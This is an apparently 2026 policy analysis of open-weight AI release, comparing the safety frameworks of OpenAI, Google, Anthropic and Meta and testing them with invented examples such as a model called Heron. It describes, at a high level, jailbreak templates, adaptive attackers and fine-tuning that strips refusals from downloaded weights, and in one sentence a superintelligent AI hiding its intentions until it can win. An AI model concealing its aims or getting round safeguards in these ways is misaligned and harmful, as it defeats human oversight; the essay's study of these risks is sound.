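For open weights, OpenAI added that testers should modify the model in the ways a malicious user feasibly could, and it acknowledged that safeguards outside the weights might not remain in place after release. It gave an example from its own service, where it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. OpenAI said that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

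At the time, OpenAI thought the difference in safeguards had limited consequences, because it did not rate even its best models as especially risky. For a model that did pose severe risks, it suggested that strengthening defenses outside the model might make open release safer. Infrastructure operators could get early access to the model to repair their systems, and governments could improve how they screen DNA orders and detect outbreaks. The developer might hold back wide release in the meantime, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it. Under this approach, crossing a threshold would delay open release, possibly for a very long time in the case of biology.

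In 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, someone on Reddit asked Altman about publishing OpenAI's weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) quotes him before the release of gpt-oss that August, welcoming an "open AI stack created in the United States" and based on democratic values. Altman did not specify in either remark what a developer should have to show about a model before publishing it.

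In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that it had not explained in detail. The spokesperson added that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that the company believed in access and that having more models was good.

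The open-weights letter appeared the next day without OpenAI's signature, and the company signed it that weekend. On 29 July Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition asking for international tools to slow AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes him as trying to be on both sides of the divide.

These positions are compatible, because a company can oppose premature restrictions on open models and still want testers to examine the most powerful ones. But OpenAI's July 2026 statements give an open developer less guidance than its 2024 comment did, because they do not specify what evidence an open model would need to pass.

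### Google's position

Google also responded to the American agency's 2024 consultation, describing openness as a spectrum, with risks that depend on how a developer releases a model, according to The Decoder. Google itself offers both open and closed models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the Gemma family as "lightweight" open models built from the same technology as Gemini, Google's closed flagship family.

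Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a fuller plan on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, with open-source representatives on its board. Laboratories would at first voluntarily share their most capable models with it up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, such models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The rules could apply to both open and closed models, wherever they came from, but models behind the frontier would be exempt.

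In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. He stressed that future closed models would also bring risks.

The effect on open models would depend largely on how the body defined the frontier. Hassabis wants it to set scores on a series of benchmarks and update them regularly as AI improves. If the required scores rise with the best models, an open model that always trails by six months might never count as a frontier model. Its developer could then publish it untested even if it had Heron's abilities. This would favour open developers. If the body instead fixed the scores at the point where models become dangerous, each line of open models would eventually reach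 them and stay above them. Hassabis's wording allows either reading. A body concerned with pathogens would need a fixed score, because knowing how to make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out.

Google joined the open-weights letter the same weekend as OpenAI. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Pichai, as "very happy" to support it. Hassabis called a strong and secure open ecosystem important. In a report carried by Webull, he added that responsible standards should guide both open and proprietary systems. That is consistent with his plan from eleven days earlier.

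### Alexander's case against seeking a ban

Alexander, who is outside the companies, worries about catastrophic AI but says in his Astral Codex Ten essay that he is neutral on open weights. He knows of no AI safety organisation that makes restricting them central to its work. A few have proposed policies that would end open-weight release, but they treat this as an unwanted side effect. Alexander would back otherwise good policies that do such "incidental damage" if their supporters admit it openly, but he would not spend effort on a ban.

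He concedes that open weights are the only way for someone to truly own an AI, and he thinks their potential benefits justify giving their defenders a chance to prove him wrong about the dangers. The rest of his argument is political. He thinks the public resents preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun, so campaigners should press for early action only when waiting for the first harm would be too late.

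A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it could win. Alexander expects criminal hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage, followed by a panic and a ban on open weights, long before hackers could make the internet unusable, so hacking does not meet the condition.

His argument is harder to apply to bioterrorism. He is somewhat reassured that most bioterrorists are incompetent, since the median death toll in a list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI would make such people twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and provoke a response. But he admits that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

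A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose attempts occur at random, *a* times a year on average, and AI takes *t* years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance that no attempt occurs in that time is

*e*^(−*at*).

If the climb takes one year, the chance of getting no warning is 37% with an average of one attempt a year and 2% with an average of four. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would make a warning more likely, but an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators find out that the attacker used an AI model.

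A ban after the first attack would also leave all the earlier open models in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore works only if those models are weak enough for society to live with, and company thresholds could help ensure that they are. A developer can decline to publish Heron without a new law and without using any of the political capital that Alexander wants to save.

### Tiers of openness

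Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that developers open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. They describe several forms of access, as well as the option of not releasing the model at all.

| Form of access | What outsiders receive | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | The weights, available to anyone | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low |
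| Verified download | The weights, available only to researchers with checked credentials | Models above a safety threshold that offer clear scientific benefits |
| Sandbox | Use of the model in a controlled environment, without the weights | Models that researchers can usefully study without holding the file |
| No release | Nothing | Models too dangerous for any of these forms |

The scheme is more permissive than a single pass-fail threshold, because a model that fails the test for open download can still be useful to outsiders. Özcan and colleagues do not ask developers to withdraw existing models, and they expect many of them to count as low-risk. They want AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods. They note that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

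Verified download is based partly on UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health and genetic data. But the more people hold the weights, the more likely a leak becomes. If each of 500 researchers had a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, deliberately or carelessly, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A developer who considered a public release of Heron intolerable could therefore share the file with only a small group. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users cannot run the model offline or keep their data on their own machines, two of the main reasons people want open weights.

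Only an open download is an open-weight release in the usual sense, so the tiers would not remove the prohibition on publishing Heron's weights. They would give researchers another form of access instead. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They regard this as responsible governance rather than a failure of openness.

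Özcan and colleagues differ most from the advocates over what to do when tests are inconclusive. They want credible evidence of safety before release, so after an unclear result the developer should not release the weights. The AI Frontiers writer would let the developer publish unless someone could show that the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would rely on testing but does not say whether to release a model when the tests are inconclusive. For a model near the frontier, this choice could matter more than the level of the threshold, since tests of rare and severe harms are often inconclusive.

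### When the same rule falls unequally

The advocates are right that an identically worded rule can burden open developers more. But that burden may come from the cost of complying or from the difficulty of passing the test, and each needs a different remedy.

How hard it is to comply depends mainly on a company's size. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder. A small start-up with closed models would also struggle, whereas Meta would not, even though it has released open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) supports using a capability threshold to exempt smaller developers, but says AI laboratories should not set its level alone.

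Exempting small companies would not help an open developer whose model is above the threshold. Heron would still pass if offered through an API and fail if released for download, because the download is riskier. Similarly, a limit on exhaust fumes falls harder on makers of dirtier engines. They could fairly complain if the law required a part that fits only their competitors' engines, but not if it just limited the fumes. Mishcon de Reya thinks a rule based on capability is also easier to justify in law than one based on openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable harm and not about how a company licenses its product.

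For the comparison to be fair, however, the test has to count all the risks of the closed model, including the chance that someone steals its weights. Let *q* be that chance. In the notation used earlier, where *W* stands for the safeguards inside the weights, *D* for those the developer operates, and an asterisk for what remains after an attacker's retraining, the expected risk of the closed release is roughly

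*(1 − q) × r(M, W + D) + q × r(M\*, W\*).*

Suppose the hosted model carries 5 units of risk, the open one carries 100, and the chance of theft, *q*, is 10%. The closed release then carries 14.5 units. Both versions exceed a limit *R* of 10, but a tester who ignored theft would score the closed one at 5 and pass it. Counting theft narrows the gap between the two versions but doesn't close it unless theft is certain.

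Exempting a model because it is open would be as hard to defend as failing it for that reason. Özcan and colleagues worry that the EU might examine closed models rigorously while letting equally capable open ones through with minimal oversight.

If open and closed models carry different risks, an honest rule will affect them differently, so unequal effects alone are not evidence of bad faith. Identical wording does not show good faith either, since a company could choose a test that it knows its competitors cannot pass.

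### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) notes that the three biggest names missing from the letter when it appeared were the closed-model leaders who would gain most from a crackdown.

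Forlini also distrusts the signatories' stated reasons. Companies that build on other firms' models would get cheaper models, and OpenAI may fear that officials will start deciding which models it can sell. These motives are plausible, but self-interest could have explained anything OpenAI did. Its revenue from closed models could explain why it had not signed on Friday, and its fear of regulation could explain why it had signed by Monday.

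Only conduct that one motive would explain and the other would not can show whether Anthropic is worried about catastrophe or hoping to burden its competitors. Its support for mandatory testing is poor evidence because either motive would explain it. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is somewhat better evidence, since a purely protectionist company should have welcomed the ban or at least kept quiet. But he wrote after days of public criticism and may have wanted to limit the damage to Anthropic's reputation. The company's work on safer open weights also counts slightly in its favour, since success would weaken the best argument against its open competitors.

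Anthropic's willingness to face a regulator is harder to interpret. The US government froze the company's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Anthropic still asks for binding rules, and it may be sincere about the risks. It may also prefer written rules with a right of appeal to another sudden freeze.

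Decisions that cost a company money would be better evidence that it is motivated by safety. For example, it might withhold a profitable hosted model because the remaining risk, including the risk of theft, is too high. It might also state in advance what test results would show that an open model is safe enough, and then accept those results when a competitor's model achieves them. If it kept objecting to a model that independent testers had found harmless, that would suggest a commercial motive. Refusing to release the weights of its own harmless models would prove little, since the company may just want to keep selling access, and it could admit that without mentioning safety.

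Much of the relevant evidence is in unpublished company documents. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and be free to publish most of their criticisms. Evaluators who reviewed several developers could check whether a company accepts a level of risk from its own hosted models that it calls intolerable from another developer's open model.

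## Meta's framework and the models released under it

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, when it was the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. It rewrote the framework on 7 April 2026, and the next day it launched a flagship model, Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private. In October it published the weights of a later version. Few companies with a threshold policy have both released and withheld the weights of leading models, so Meta's record is useful for studying how thresholds affect release decisions. But Meta also had commercial reasons for each decision, which makes the effect of the thresholds hard to isolate.

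### The rule of February 2025

Meta published its first framework with a post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, in which it called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership. The framework was stricter than the post might suggest. Meta (2025) began with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, its experts wrote threat scenarios of how someone might cause it. Meta then assigned a model to one of three levels based on how much it would help someone carry out those scenarios.

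Meta's framework classed a model as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing a Critical model. A model was High if it gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario, making someone much better at a key task, but did not enable the whole scenario. Meta marked this level "Do not release" and limited access to a core research team. It marked the Moderate level, for models that gave no significant uplift, "Release".

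Meta's "Do not release" rule reads as a formal prohibition, but it did not apply only to open weights, because Meta counted deployment in its own products as release. If Meta had built a model with dangerous biology skills, the rule would have barred it from deploying the model in WhatsApp as well as from posting the weights on Hugging Face.

The headings were also stricter than the procedure beneath them. In the same row of the table, Meta told its staff to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", and presumably it could release the model once they had done so. Elsewhere it promised to weigh risks against benefits for any model below Critical, including High ones. Even at Critical, Meta could look for remaining obstacles to the catastrophe, add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, after which the model might drop to High.

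It is also unclear how many models the rule covered. Meta defined frontier AI in the glossary as models that exceed the most advanced existing models, but in the introduction it wrote "match or exceed". Under the glossary's definition, a company slightly behind its rivals could have published its best model without consulting the thresholds. In the same document, Meta said it intended to continue releasing models openly.

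### What changed in April 2026

The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the three levels but changes the criteria for each level and what happens when a model meets them.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment |
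| What Meta does | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| What makes a model High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| What Meta does | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Lowest level | Moderate: "Release" | Moderate or lower: "Deploy" |

The new consequences of a risk rating are less strict. In its log of changes, Meta states that a model at any level may now proceed if safeguards bring its risk down to moderate or lower and the company has validated them. Previously, a model rated High stayed inside the company at least until its rating changed.

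The new triggers are easier to meet. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, whereas it "uniquely enables" one only if it is an essential controlling factor. Suppose three companies have models that are equally good at explaining how to make a pathogen. An attacker who couldn't get one could use another, so no single model is essential. Under the 2025 definition, none would be Critical, however dangerous they were. Under the 2026 definition, each could be a material factor, and each would be at least High.

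The tightening is clearest at the Critical level. The 2025 threshold for High was already significant uplift, and it is unclear whether being a material factor is a lower standard. But Meta widened the rule in other ways. Its main hacking scenario used to involve breaking into a fully patched corporate network protected by the best available practices. It now involves a network with security typical of its kind, which lowers the threshold because such a network is easier to breach.

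Meta also changed what counts as a new danger. In 2025 an outcome qualified only if nobody could already achieve it with existing tools and resources. In 2026 Meta added that those resources exclude general-purpose AI, so a danger can now count as new even if another developer's model already creates it. However, Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, which is not entirely consistent with this change.

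Meta's framework keeps one part of the old prohibition. A model is still Critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. Because Meta may deploy a Critical model only after mitigating the risk, the framework rules out that deployment. This is most likely to happen with open release, because it leaves Meta with the fewest safeguards. Meta could instead propose a hosted service, in which case the same model might be rated only High.

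Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the testing and reporting, but less so of the consequences. The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" loosens the restrictions on hosted products, because Meta can add many safeguards to them. For open weights, the wider triggers apply to more models, and the new permission helps only if Meta has safeguards that a downloader cannot remove.

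### How the 2026 text treats released weights

Meta lists five kinds of deployment: internal use, access for a few vetted outsiders, a trial with a small share of users, a closed release in its products, and open release. It rates risk for the planned deployment, so one model can have two ratings. Meta commits to "domain-specific capability training" before it releases weights or lets customers fine-tune them. This means training the model further on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. OpenAI ran a comparable test on gpt-oss.

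In hacking, for example, this can lead to different ratings for the hosted and open versions of a model. Meta starts with simple puzzles, each involving one target and few defences. If a model can solve at least 75% of the puzzles in any category when allowed ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High for that deployment and holds off on the deployment until harder tests are complete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves 70% of the puzzles as a hosted service and 82% after further training on hacking. Meta would rate the hosted version Moderate or lower without further testing, but would provisionally rate the open version High.

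Meta then tests the safeguards against the kind of attacker the deployment would face. For a closed model, it assumes someone who can send requests and knows the best techniques for getting past refusals. For open weights, it also assumes someone who can change the model's behaviour through further training. In the notation used earlier, an open release must satisfy *r(M\*, W\*) < R*, where the asterisks mark what is left after retraining and *R* is the top of the "moderate or lower" level. In the 2025 framework, Meta asked staff to account for tools that an attacker might add to a model, but did not describe an attacker who retrains the model.

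Meta may also consider an attacker's costs, including access to computing power, which gives it some discretion over open releases. It could argue that few attackers would manage to retrain a very large model because doing so is expensive. But the cost to the average attacker matters less than the cost to the first one willing to share a model with its safeguards removed, because others could then use that copy without retraining the model themselves.

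The framework's rules on weight security fit open release awkwardly. For models at the High level, Meta requires heightened access controls to prevent anyone from taking or tampering with the weights, and it assigns the level before applying safeguards. Read literally, this means Meta could never publish the weights of a High model, because publishing them ends access control. Meta is very unlikely to have meant this, since it explains at length how to test models for open release. The more natural reading is that the controls apply until safeguards have reduced the risk, after which the security required depends on how the model is deployed. Meta would do well to state this explicitly.

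### An example with the biology criteria

Meta illustrates what adequate safeguards for biology might look like using BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time when asked directly, and at least 40% of the time under every attack in a typical set. Meta may raise these figures where a model's abilities or its deployment increase the risk.

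Suppose Meta had built Heron and rated it High for biology before safeguards. All the scores below are invented.

| Version of Heron | Safe answers to direct questions | Safe answers under the most effective attack | Meets 80% and 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with filters | 97% | 74% | Yes |
| Downloaded weights, unchanged | 91% | 55% | Yes |
| Downloaded weights, after an attacker retrains them | 6% | 3% | No |
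| Weights with a hypothetical tamper-resistant safeguard, after the same retraining | 84% | 46% | Yes |

The hosted version of Heron passes. The unchanged weights also pass, because Heron's training makes it refuse most questions even without the filters. But Meta has committed to considering attackers who retrain the model, and the safeguards fail against them. Meta could miss this and conclude that Heron was safe to publish if it tested only with cleverly worded prompts. The open release therefore fails unless Meta finds a safeguard like the one in the last row.

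The 2025 headings would have marked every version of Heron "Do not release". The 2026 rule allows release of the hosted version, and of the weights if their safeguards survive retraining. On UK AISI's evidence from 2025, nobody could meet that condition. Until the technology improves, the rule therefore prevents, in practice, the release of weights for any model that would be High in that form.

Even the retrained version's 46% would be less reassuring than it looks. If a model answers safely 40% of the time under attack and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of getting at least one harmful answer. Only a hosted service can cut off someone who keeps trying, so if 40% is a sensible floor for a hosted model, it is too low for a downloadable one. Meta would need to set a higher figure for open weights, which it left itself room to do.

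### Muse Spark

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the launch on 8 April as a clean break from Llama, Meta's earlier family of open models, which had a middling reception. Muse Spark was proprietary, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, explains the company's risk rating for the model. Muse Spark matched other leading models in biology and scored well above the expert baseline on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. But such knowledge has many harmless uses, so Meta also tested whether the model could help with the steps at which attackers usually fail. With the consultancy Faculty, it wrote 44 tasks covering chemical weapons, biological weapons and the practical side of an attack,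 such as planning and avoiding detection. It tested a version of Muse Spark trained to refuse as little as possible, and used another technique to get past the remaining refusals.

Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and another AI model marked the answers. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points. Muse Spark reached that standard on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 practical ones. It had no internet access or other tools, so Meta regards the scores as a lower bound. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the answers and agreed that, without safeguards, Muse Spark could lower the barriers for an attacker. Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to its threat scenarios, so it rated the model High for chemical and biological risk.

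The scores warrant caution because experts disagreed about how to design and mark the tasks, and because half marks on a written procedure do not show that a novice could carry it out in a laboratory. But the framework requires the danger to be ruled out, and these results plainly did not rule it out.

Meta then tested its safeguards on the BioTIER questions. Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98% of them when asked directly and between about 93% and 99% under each of five standard attacks. These rates are far above the illustrative 80% and 40%. Meta also described systems for detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over time. With these safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

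The five attacks were fixed templates, such as hiding a question in a poem or an encyclopedia article. In a separate test of general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark and 31.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The biology safeguards may well be stronger than the general ones, but tests with fixed attacks do not show how well they would hold up against someone who keeps trying.

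More important for open release, Meta measured the refusals of the hosted system, filters included, and left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". The assessment therefore shows that Muse Spark was High before safeguards and that hosted safeguards were enough. Meta had not run the test for open release, so the assessment is not evidence that Meta's threshold stopped a release that the company wanted.

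Meta's comparison with other models complicates the safety case for keeping the weights private. Meta ran the same 44 tasks on three unnamed open-weight models. The best of them reached the "possibly enabling" standard on 8 of the chemical tasks, 9 of the biological ones and 12 of the practical ones, almost the same as Muse Spark, so anyone could already download a model with similar abilities. Under the 2025 definition of "uniquely enable", that would have been almost enough to rule out a Critical rating, but under the 2026 framework a model can be a material factor even if others would have served.

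Open developers also need to improve ordinary refusals. In the same report, two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused 21% and 13% of the BioTIER questions, so both would miss the 80% mark even before anyone retrained them. Closing that gap would require more safety training, not new science, but making the refusals survive further training is harder.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters, distilled from Muse Spark to run on people's own computers. It published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify them and use them commercially. *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a copy of Meta's model card hosted by Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, includes the risk assessment.

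Meta placed Muse Glimmer outside its definition of Frontier AI because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Under the April definition, a model is frontier if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or if it is likely to match or exceed a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Muse Spark's High rating in effect made it the standard of comparison for later models.

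Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas. It inferred the rating for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same rating. For chemistry and biology, it ran new tests, including the tasks on which Muse Spark had done worryingly well. The card also gives benchmark scores for the larger Kimi K3, which can be compared with those Meta had reported for Muse Spark, although the test conditions may have differed slightly.

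| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 75.2 | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 87.3 | 81.9 |

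Muse Glimmer trails Muse Spark by 12 or 13 points on the two troubleshooting tests, which are closest to practical laboratory work, and by less than four points on human pathogens and general hazardous knowledge in biology. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so its release was unlikely to create new threats. Together with the moderate rating on the tasks about attackers' obstacles, this is reasonable support for publishing it. Meta judged the model to be below the threshold, so the threshold did not rule out release.

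The definition that put Muse Glimmer outside the framework is harder to defend. It compares a new model with Muse Spark, which was above the High threshold by an unknown amount. A model slightly weaker than Muse Spark might therefore also be High without safeguards and still fall outside the framework. Meta could publish its weights without first having to train it on dangerous material. Yet Muse Spark was safe enough to deploy only with filters and monitoring, which the weaker open model would lack.

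A better definition would depend on whether a model might reach High in its planned deployment. Meta voluntarily tested roughly this for Muse Glimmer, but the card describes benchmarks and task evaluations, and does not report the domain-specific training that the framework would have required for the open release of a frontier model.

### The open weights of Muse Spark 1.2

Muse Spark 1.2, a version built for programming and long tasks, came out on 5 August. LLM Reference, a database of models, lists it as proprietary at launch, with no public weights. Customers paid $1.25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $4.25 per million output tokens.

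Meta released the weights ten weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the weights are available through Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though apparently not all, can use the model for free. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a qualified return to openness.

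So Zuckerberg's promise of open models extended to the main Muse Spark line, not just to a small model derived from it. But Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's best model by the time it was released. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* developer page had already listed a newer version, and Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026), Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark Open fell short of Muse Wonder.

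Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own safety considerations. It evaluated the model for the most severe risks under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and reported that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon.

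That sentence could describe two very different results. If Meta rated Muse Spark Open moderate or lower before safeguards, even after training it on dangerous material, then the model was below the threshold and its release doesn't show whether a model above the threshold can pass. If Meta rated it High and then found that safeguards in the weights were enough, the release is an important counterexample to the claim that no open-weight model can meet such conditions, because it would mean Meta thought its safeguards could withstand retraining.

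Muse Spark's history suggests the second result. The original model was rated High for chemistry and biology, and a later version would probably know at least as much. Under the April framework, a minor modification keeps the original model's rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. But version 1.2 may have been more than a minor modification. Meta could also have removed hazardous knowledge from the open version, refined its tests, or changed the thresholds when it renamed the framework. The announcement gives no rating before safeguards, so it is unclear which of these happened.

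It is also unclear from the announcement how well the safeguards withstood retraining. Meta says the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but if they only show strong refusals in an unchanged model, they resemble the second row of the Heron table, where the model passes only because nobody has retrained it. Retraining is a realistic possibility for Muse Spark Open, because Meta and the team behind PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, released it with software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Meta encourages developers to customise it.

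The model's size gives some protection. Meta says that two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can run it. Retraining all 816 billion parameters by the usual method would take about 13 terabytes, at about 16 bytes per parameter. Lighter methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and need far less memory, though still more than most individuals have. Meta could reasonably count the cost of this hardware in its assessment, but a group could rent the computers, retrain the model once and share the result.

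### Commercial and safety explanations

Meta became more cautious before Muse Spark existed. In mid-2025, The Decoder reported that a policy paper by Zuckerberg signalled more restraint about open source and that Meta did not seem to plan to release its most advanced AI. This was at least eight months before Meta published a High rating for any Muse model, so the rating cannot have prompted the change, although Meta may have expected such a rating.

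Meta also had business reasons to change at about the same time. *Life After Llama* recounts that in June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, brought in Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer, and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that has spent so much may want to stop giving the results to competitors. By the summer of 2026, Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories' "very high margins" and points out that Meta can subsidise its prices with advertising revenue.

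The framework does little to separate these motives. Wang's office oversees Meta's testing and safeguards and must approve model releases. According to the Muse Spark report, the model's risk level was decided mainly by the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to that office. The executive responsible for building competitive models therefore also makes the final decision on whether one is safe enough to publish. This is a natural arrangement inside a company, and Meta's board and compliance staff provide some oversight.

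Safety explains some of what Meta did. It kept Muse Spark's weights private after a High rating, published a weaker model that it had tested, and added safety training before releasing a strong one, as a company concerned about biological risks would have done. Releasing Muse Spark Open also lets other companies host the model and compete with Meta's own service, if the licence allows it. A company interested only in selling access would have had little reason to release it.

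A commercial strategy explains the same sequence at least as well. Meta kept its best model closed while it was new, published a small model that did not compete with it, and released the weights of version 1.2 three days after launching a better product. Cheap or free models also put pressure on rivals that depend on selling access, which fits Zuckerberg's complaint about their margins. Meta had another reason to appear open because it had signed the July letter defending open weights. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power the foundation of safety, which would be an awkward view to hold if Meta kept every strong model private.

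Some details favour the commercial explanation. If Meta had kept Muse Spark closed in April mainly because of the threshold, it would have had good reason to test the weights against retraining, because only that test could show whether it could publish them. Instead, it assessed the hosted product. The licence for Muse Spark Open also restricts some commercial use, which protects Meta's revenue but would not deter a terrorist. Muse Glimmer, which posed less of a commercial threat, had no such restrictions.

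The timing of the evidence also weakens the safety explanation. In the April framework, Meta promises a detailed report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and an update when it moves a model from closed to open release. For Muse Spark Open, Meta published the weights first and said the full evaluation report would follow. If outsiders find a mistake in the report, it will be too late to stop the release.

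The additional safety training suggests that the framework, or the concern behind it, affected how Meta released the model. It is much harder to show that either affected the timing. Meta could have spent the ten weeks between the closed and open versions of 1.2 on safety work, waiting for Muse Wonder, or both. If the full report shows that Meta rated the open version High, trained it to do harm and found that its safeguards held, safety work would be a convincing explanation for the delay. Other developers would also have their first example of the evidence a company would accept before publishing a model above its own threshold.

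## What OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's frameworks require before weights are released

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written much less about open release than Meta, which has explained how it would test a dangerous model before publishing the weights. None of the three expressly forbids open release of a model above a threshold, but each asks for safeguards that nobody can yet build into weights that anyone can download. Only Google DeepMind makes an exception for open weights, and that exception applies just to its security requirements.

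### Safeguards against misuse and against theft

AI developers use deployment safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account bans, to limit what customers can get out of a model. They use security safeguards, such as access controls, encryption and staff background checks, to protect the weights from theft.

A closed model may need both to pass. In the earlier example with invented figures, a model carried 5 units of risk when hosted and 100 once someone had the weights, and a 10% chance of theft put the hosted version over the limit of 10. If better security cuts that chance to 1%, the expected risk falls to

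*0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95,*

and the hosted version passes. Publishing the weights has the same effect as certain theft, so it brings the risk to 100.

A developer could in principle meet a deployment requirement with safeguards built into the weights. If someone develops refusals that survive retraining, Heron may meet the requirement. But no technical advance can satisfy a requirement to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights, because open release gives the weights to them. If that requirement lasts as long as the model is dangerous, it formally bars open release, even if its drafters never considered open models.

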